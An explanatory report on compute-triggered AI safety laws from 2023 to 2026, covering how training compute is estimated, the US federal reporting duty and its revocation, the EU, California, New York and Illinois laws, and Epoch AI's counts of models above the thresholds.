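# Compute-triggered AI safety laws, 2023 to 2026: what they produced

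## What a compute threshold is and which laws used one

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Between 2023 and 2026, the United States federal government, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each adopted such a threshold. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the American governments set theirs at 10^26. The duties concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. They largely require developers to disclose information, by telling a government about a model, publishing a document on how they handle risk, or reporting an accident.

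These laws have had little time to work. President Biden created the federal duty by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token, the computer calculates a prediction by multiplying and adding with the parameters, measures the error, and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defines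 a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part.

A FLOP is a quantity of work, like a kilometre driven, not a speed. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, mistakenly gives the unit of the state thresholds as operations per second. The order used both measures, setting a threshold of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, whose owner had to report its existence, location and power. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve well under their chips' maximum, so several weeks is a better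 guess.

For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. On the way forward each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The way back costs about twice as much, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on the inputs to each layer of the model and also how it depends on that layer's weights, and this adds 4. The formula ignores some smaller items, and it needs an adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network: there N is the number of parameters active for a token.

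Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. Meta's model therefore falls into the AI Act's strictest tier but does not meet California's threshold.

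The laws also differ in what computation they count. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. New York and Illinois copied this wording. It leaves some doubt about whether a firm that fine-tunes another company's model must count the original training run. Executive Order 14110 referred only to the computing power with which a model "was trained". All the American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower its total by training in integer arithmetic. The EU counts only floating-point operations.

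### Why legislators counted compute

An alternative to a compute threshold is to regulate models by what they can do. Executive Order 14110 began with this approach, defining a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. But a model has to be tested to see whether it meets that definition, and developers need to know earlier whether the law applies. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions, and set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary had done so. That figure has outlasted the order, which, according to CSIS, inspired the high thresholds in the state bills.

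Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training ends, and usually before training starts. Developers have to choose the model's size and the amount of data before reserving machines for a large run, and the multiplication above takes a minute. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to exceed that number. The California Legislature also told the state's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year from 2027, to aim for tests that are simple, that a person can apply before training or deploying a model, and that outsiders can verify. These instructions apply to future revisions and don't officially explain the original number. Compute clearly does well on simplicity and timing, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the estimate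 needs figures that many developers keep to themselves.

Compute also tracks cost, because more operations require more chips running for longer. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the targets of SB 53 as "developers of the most powerful and expensive models". New York's legislature first passed a bill covering companies that had spent $100 million or more on compute, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted while the New York bill awaited the governor's signature. The link between operations and dollars weakens over time, because 10^26 operations cost less as chips improve, while the legal threshold stays the same. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimated that only a few companies and models may now meet the state thresholds, and that the number could rise rapidly by 2030.

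The third attraction of a high threshold, and perhaps the strongest politically, is that it spares small firms. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also added a revenue test. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties under the Act. It must publish a safety framework, provide summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report about every three months on the risks of using its own models internally. A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic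 risk. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

None of this requires compute to be a close measure of danger. Whether it is one is disputed, and the drafters allowed for potentially dangerous models below the main thresholds. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

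### The five laws

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, both closely follow California's SB 53.

| Law | Compute threshold | Further conditions | Main duty | Date of effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US federal) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No revenue test; separate duty for owners of large computing clusters | Report training activity, security measures, ownership of model weights and safety test results to the federal government | Signed 30 October 2023; Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
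| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Model on the EU market; Commission may designate models below the line | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | In force; amended July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | In force |
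| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California; exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, awaiting its effective date |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, awaiting its effective date |

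The federal threshold is the only one in the table that is no longer in effect. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, and no mandatory federal threshold has replaced the one it set. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses.

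The EU's AI Act works differently from the American laws. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places those with systemic risk in a stricter tier. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in that tier, but its provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The supervisor is the AI Office, a function of the European Commission with no separate legal existence. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides that references to the Office mean the Commission.

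New York's law ended up close to California's because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of changes, and then signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services received broad powers to write and enforce rules. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies its law as the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but in August 2026 KPMG still thought it unclear whether the task force would target the California, New York and Illinois laws.

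### Four outcomes to look for

Judging what the laws produced requires knowing which developers and models the thresholds covered, who reported, what regulators learned from the reports, and whether developers changed how they handle risk. Each question relies on a different kind of evidence, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Whether a law covers a developer can mostly be calculated. When a developer publishes a model's parameter and training token counts, as with Llama, anyone can work out the training compute. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer it from chips, running time or cost. They also have to check the company's revenue. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists can confirm which companies consider themselves covered, but not which others should have filed.

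Companies must publish their safety frameworks and, on the day of a release, their transparency reports, so anyone can read both on the companies' websites. Notifications to the Commission, incident reports and quarterly summaries on internal use go to officials, and the public learns of them only if the agency or the company chooses to mention them.

What a regulator learned is even harder to establish from outside. Signs of it appear in supervisory acts such as formal requests for information or fines, in official statements, and in the periodic reports that the states must produce. A filing shows that information reached an agency, but not that anyone there read it or acted on it.

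The natural way to look for changes in practice is to compare companies' safety documents from before and after a law, and to look at how the companies behaved when something went wrong. But the legislatures of both California and New York found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, and legislated because some of the reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The existence of a framework in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a law had any effect. A new commitment that appears just before a deadline is better evidence, although customers, investors or a recent accident may also explain it.

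Much of the reporting is confidential by law. California exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The New York State Senate text also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly extended the protection to unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

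The lack of a public incident report therefore doesn't show that nobody filed one, since a filed report may be confidential. The states' periodic reports will help only a little, because all three states must anonymise and aggregate what they publish about incidents. California's first report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

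## The official record of the US federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The federal reporting duty was the first of the five to take effect. The government sent AI companies a demand for information on 26 January 2024, and President Trump revoked the order behind it 360 days later. Two official statements confirm that companies reported in that time, but neither names a company, and no company's report is known to be public.

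### What the order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. A company could therefore have to report before it had trained any model. The provisional thresholds for reporting were 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models of biological sequences such as DNA.

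A developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training against break-ins and cyberattacks. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model behave dangerously, and describe what it had done to improve on those results.

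The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, and it gave Commerce no power to delay or block a release.

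The separate duty for large computing clusters applied only if the machines were in a single data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. An owner had to report even if it only rented the machines out, so Commerce could learn where very large training runs were possible, whether or not a developer had announced one.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a model that could help with cyberattacks, again with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce had a draft ready by the end of January 2024. The rule would have helped the government find foreign training runs, but it did not cover how developers tested their models.

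### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to make such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the scheme and also administers export controls, gave its legal argument in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

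BIS started from a clause that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act, expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models and whether it should encourage more. BIS wanted the safety results because an unreliable model could kill people in military use, an insecure one could be sabotaged, and adversaries might use a model to develop weapons.

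Critics replied that the Act was about producing things. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that demands for information were unrelated to the Act's traditional goals of boosting production, stockpiling, or giving priority to the purchase of tangible goods. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made a similar objection to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a hearing in June 2024, saying that the Act was meant for wartime supplies of munitions, that the country was not at war, and that the AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo answered that modern defence was "not tanks and missiles" but technology, including AI, chips, satellites and drones. Their exchange appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, an advocacy group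 that opposed the duty, added that semiconductors were a poor comparison, since the government was not trying to increase the production of AI models and there was no shortage to remedy.

The argument about tangible goods seems weak, since a clause explicitly covers information for industry studies. The duty's purpose was harder for the administration to defend, because a continuing duty to submit safety tests looks more like product regulation than a study of industrial capacity. Officials sometimes described it as a safety check on products. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", as Carrier Management (2024) reported. That is a reason for a consumer safety law, and BIS's later legal argument hardly relied on it. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the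 Act's application to AI complicated and thinks it depends on exactly what the government demands. No court is known to have ruled on the reporting duty, and the revocation left the question open.

### What Commerce collected

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo described the requirement more broadly in an article on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review website, saying companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", together with their safety data. Taken literally, this would include models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. No public copy of the questionnaire is known, so the survey's actual scope can't be checked. Raimondo also told Reuters that companies would have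 30 days to respond and that any company unwilling to comply was "a red flag for me" (Shepardson, 2024).

Three days after BIS issued the survey, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting duty among completed tasks and stated that companies "now must share this information". This is good evidence that the government had demanded the information, but not that any company had answered, since the 30-day response period had barely begun.

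Evidence that companies had answered the survey came later in the year. In the September proposal, BIS wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey and explained what the new rule would require of "companies that completed the survey". More specifically, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had notified the Department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. Both statements come from the agency responsible for the scheme, and the second appeared in a list of achievements shortly before a presidential election. But it would be surprising if both were false, especially because the surveyed companies had good reason to read the proposed rule.

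No company is documented by name as having reported. The article on the Stanford website mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies whose projects the government would now learn about. This was a reasonable presumption about who would receive the survey, but the article appeared before any answer was due, and OpenAI had not responded to its author's request for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic let a government institute test their models in 2024 under voluntary agreements, which are not evidence of what either company filed under the DPA.

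The official statements also don't establish that any model had passed 10^26 operations. BIS estimated in September 2024 that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It added that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch. Companies could still have had plenty to report, because the duty also covered plans and clusters. The red-team results are harder to explain, because a company can only test a model that exists. Either some companies reported on models below the threshold, or at least one model had crossed it by October. The official record doesn't show which, so dating the first crossing depends on the outside estimates in the next section.

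No freedom-of-information suit is known to have produced the companies' answers to the survey. On 14 November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked Commerce and NIST for records about the order. It sued both agencies in January 2024 after receiving no response (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Complaint*, 2024). The group wanted to know why the administration had invoked emergency powers, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). It made its request more than two months before the survey, so it could not have been asking for the companies' answers.

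A later freedom-of-information request would probably have failed too, because agencies can withhold information that another statute protects. The DPA prohibits the government from publishing information obtained this way unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The public record would therefore look the same whether the companies sent detailed test results or a few vague paragraphs, and whether or not an official acted on them. The duty has no documented effect on how any company handled risk.

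### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and the September 2024 proposal would have turned the survey into a regular procedure. A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, and 14 days to resubmit its answers if BIS found them incomplete. It would have had seven days to respond to requests for clarification, unless BIS extended the deadline. A company that reported activity in one quarter and had none afterwards would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

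The text of the regulation made compute the only test for a notice, covering any training run above 10^26 operations regardless of what the finished model could do. BIS defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the convention that gives the 6 in the formula for training compute.

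BIS raised the minimum network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which might have brought in machines spread over several buildings. BIS kept the threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models but planned to cover those models in a separate survey. There is no known public record that it sent one.

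BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. If 15 companies had reported, the top of BIS's range, each would have spent an average of about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's working time. That is little staff time for a company able to pay for a training run of this size. BIS described all the companies as "well-resourced technology companies" and concluded that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses.

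BIS asked for comments by 11 October 2024 on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store information that it called "extremely sensitive". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the rule. The group repeated its objection to the use of the DPA and argued that the requirements would burden developers, might stifle innovation and would threaten proprietary business information. BIS's own estimate of the hours makes the complaint about burden hard to believe. The worry about proprietary information was more serious, because a government database of training plans and security measures would be an attractive target for spies, and a legal ban on publication would not protect it from theft.

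### Revocation and the control on model weights

Trump's election made the rule's future doubtful. He had promised to repeal the order, but shortly before he took office the Mercatus Center thought it unclear whether he would repeal all of it. Buchanan expected much of Biden's AI policy to survive. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

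BIS is not known to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposed one. The revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out. Quarterly reporting could hardly have started before then, because comments closed four days before the October reporting date. Even if BIS had finished the rule immediately afterwards, the first practicable date for notices would have been 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only time BIS is known to have collected reports from developers. The DPA remained in force, and the power it gives to demand information did not depend on Biden's order. LawAI notes that Congress most recently extended the act through September 2026.

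In January 2025, in its last full week, the Biden administration also used 10^26 operations as the threshold for an export control. BIS's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more compute than that, with exceptions for some companies based in the United States and allied countries. It did not apply to models whose developers had already published the weights. The rule was meant to keep the most capable models away from foreign rivals, and it did not require developers to report safety tests.

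Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, told its staff not to enforce it, and promised a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register. It is unclear whether that notice ever appeared. If it did not, the licence requirement may have remained in the regulations after the government stopped enforcing it.

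### Voluntary arrangements since the revocation

The federal government began testing AI models by agreement with companies under Biden and continued under Trump. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a non-regulatory body within NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Buchanan said at a Washington event that December that companies took part "on a 100 percent voluntary basis" and that the tests had included an OpenAI system released the previous Friday, according to CSIS's transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

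The public knows the names of five companies that agreed to voluntary testing, but not the name of any company that answered the mandatory survey. The agreements are evidence of cooperation, but they do not reveal what the testers found or whether a company changed a model as a result.

In June 2026 Trump went further with Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to *Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit against four federal agencies, developers would give the government access up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. They would also give selected "trusted partners" early access. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days and that the administration had dropped a stricter version two weeks earlier, after companies complained of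 overregulation. The final order, as published in the Federal Register, forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. It also provides for giving such models, where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, for cyber defence.

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. Agencies must set the threshold through classified benchmarking, meaning secret tests of what a model can do. These tests could be a better measure of danger than compute, but because they are secret, outsiders cannot work out which models the government considers covered.

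On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led the company to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy, which is a party to a dispute about the government's secrecy, says officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators later cited the directive in a letter criticising the administration's "unpredictable approach". The directive is the clearest public example of federal action against particular models in these years, and BIS issued it under neither a compute-triggered duty nor the new voluntary scheme.

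On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for early access, but it did not publish the document or identify the participants. Fortune, citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and proposed edits in late July. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but declined to describe its contents. Protect Democracy requested the text, the list of participants and the legal basis on 7 August, and sued on 1 September after the agencies had produced no documents. Its complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. Protect Democracy makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that it thinks the claim is true but has not yet proved it.

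The text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is public. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from gaining unintended access to computer systems. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator that check whether these controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

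The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. This will make results hard to compare. Audit reports go to the company's own board, whereas under Biden's order test results went to the Commerce Department. An outside auditor could in principle examine a developer's safeguards more closely than BIS could with a questionnaire, but a critical audit would have no automatic legal consequence.

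Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists some dates that administration officials and the companies have since agreed on. The companies are to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

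## How many models crossed the thresholds

The best public count of models above the thresholds dates from mid-2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. It placed two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26, but called its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. No known list of similar quality covers the models released since.

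### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch works from a developer's own disclosures where it can. If the developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens, Epoch multiplies them, as in the Llama example earlier. If the developer has described its hardware instead, the estimate is

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

where peak speed is in FLOP per second and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch analysis of three AI companies, assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a company ran 10,000 of these chips for 90 days, that range would give anything from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25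 FLOP.

Some developers disclose a model's total training compute or its training cost. Inflection AI reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would put that at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Epoch entered 10^25 anyway, because Inflection-2.5 did better on tests than Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute. Epoch estimated Mistral Large's compute from its known training cost and a cloud company's chip prices. Anthropic commented that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which let Epoch estimate only a range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

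When a developer discloses too little to estimate compute directly, Epoch infers it from test scores. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the compute and standard test scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the undisclosed model's score. It repeats this for every available test and takes the median estimate. It includes only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because training methods have improved and older models needed more compute for the same score.

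Epoch checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch used the same method to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for both Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so either model could be below the EU threshold.

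The method doesn't work for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher because they compute at length before answering. For these models and for video generators, Epoch judged only whether they had probably passed 10^25 FLOP. It listed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because they produced better videos than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had enough hardware. Eight of the 33 entries have no numerical estimate.

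In its wider database, Epoch AI describes its "confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, its "likely" records within 10, and its "speculative" records within 30. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 10^26 could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that includes both legal thresholds.

### Models and developers above each threshold

The 33 models in the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Z.ai had two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia had one each. Epoch rated nine of the compute estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It also named 22 models that were probably below 10^25 FLOP but that it could not confidently rule out.

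The number of models under the AI Act's strictest tier could be higher or lower than 33. Epoch did not limit its list to models on the EU market, and it included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. It also included Inflection-2 at exactly 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Act's presumption applies only above that figure. Epoch tried to count variants of the same model only once, but it listed o1 and o3 separately, even though OpenAI probably built them on an earlier model. The list also doesn't show how many models companies have notified the Commission about.

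*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations. President Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty a month earlier. If Epoch is right, the red-team results that the Commerce Department mentioned in October 2024 probably concerned models below the threshold, although a company might have tested a larger model that it never released. xAI almost certainly did much of Grok-3's training while the duty was in force, so it should have had something to report, but no public record shows whether it filed a report.

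GPT-4.5, which OpenAI also released in February 2025, may have crossed 10^26 FLOP too. Epoch's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, but an error of average size could put the true figure above 10^26. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests a larger figure. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if the two runs cost similar amounts, GPT-4.5 was probably above the American threshold.

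In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Had growth continued at that rate after Grok 4, the largest run by September 2026 would have used around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth slowed, or companies carried out larger runs that outsiders could not measure. No public estimate is known for any closed frontier model released in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models that BIS restricted in June.

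This also makes the forecasts impossible to check. In May 2025, Epoch extrapolated past trends in investment, chip prices and the number of new models to forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its forecast ranged from about 10 under more pessimistic assumptions about the industry's growth to about 80 under more optimistic ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly forecasts the number of models above the EU threshold.

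| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Not given | First known model, Grok-3 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 | 33 models from 12 developers; 22 more uncertain | 2 models, one of them speculative | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | No count found | No count found; largest known run is Grok 4 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Not given | About 30 models; range 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
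| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 models | Not given | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | Not given | About 235 models; range 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

A much lower count of 12 models has also circulated. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributed this count to an Epoch "Frontier Compute Report" of April 2026, but no known Epoch publication has that title. Less than two weeks later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026) raised the count to more than 30 and could not explain the change.

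Most likely, 12 was the number of developers. Epoch's mid-2025 list has the same number of developers, and Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* gives 12 as the number of organisations that have trained a model above 10^25. The website may instead have counted only part of Epoch's database. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) distinguishes "notable" models, which meet certain criteria for importance, from "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. A count of 12 is very unlikely to be right for all models, because Epoch would have had to withdraw most of its earlier estimates. The website is also unreliable on growth, since it attributes to Epoch a rate of 44-fold a year for frontier compute, about nine times the rate Epoch gives.

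### What the training total misses

Even a perfect count would be a weaker indicator of how many capable models exist than it was in 2023, partly because developers now train models differently. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In post-training, the developer improves it with methods such as reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that pre-training most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. Around September 2024, researchers found much more productive ways to use reinforcement learning. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

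Epoch illustrated the saving with a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, cutting its total compute by almost nine-tenths. The resulting model could fall below a legal threshold without being less capable.

Something similar probably happened with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. According to Epoch, pressure from competitors left OpenAI without time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 was below the American threshold too and would not count as a frontier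 model under SB 53's definition.

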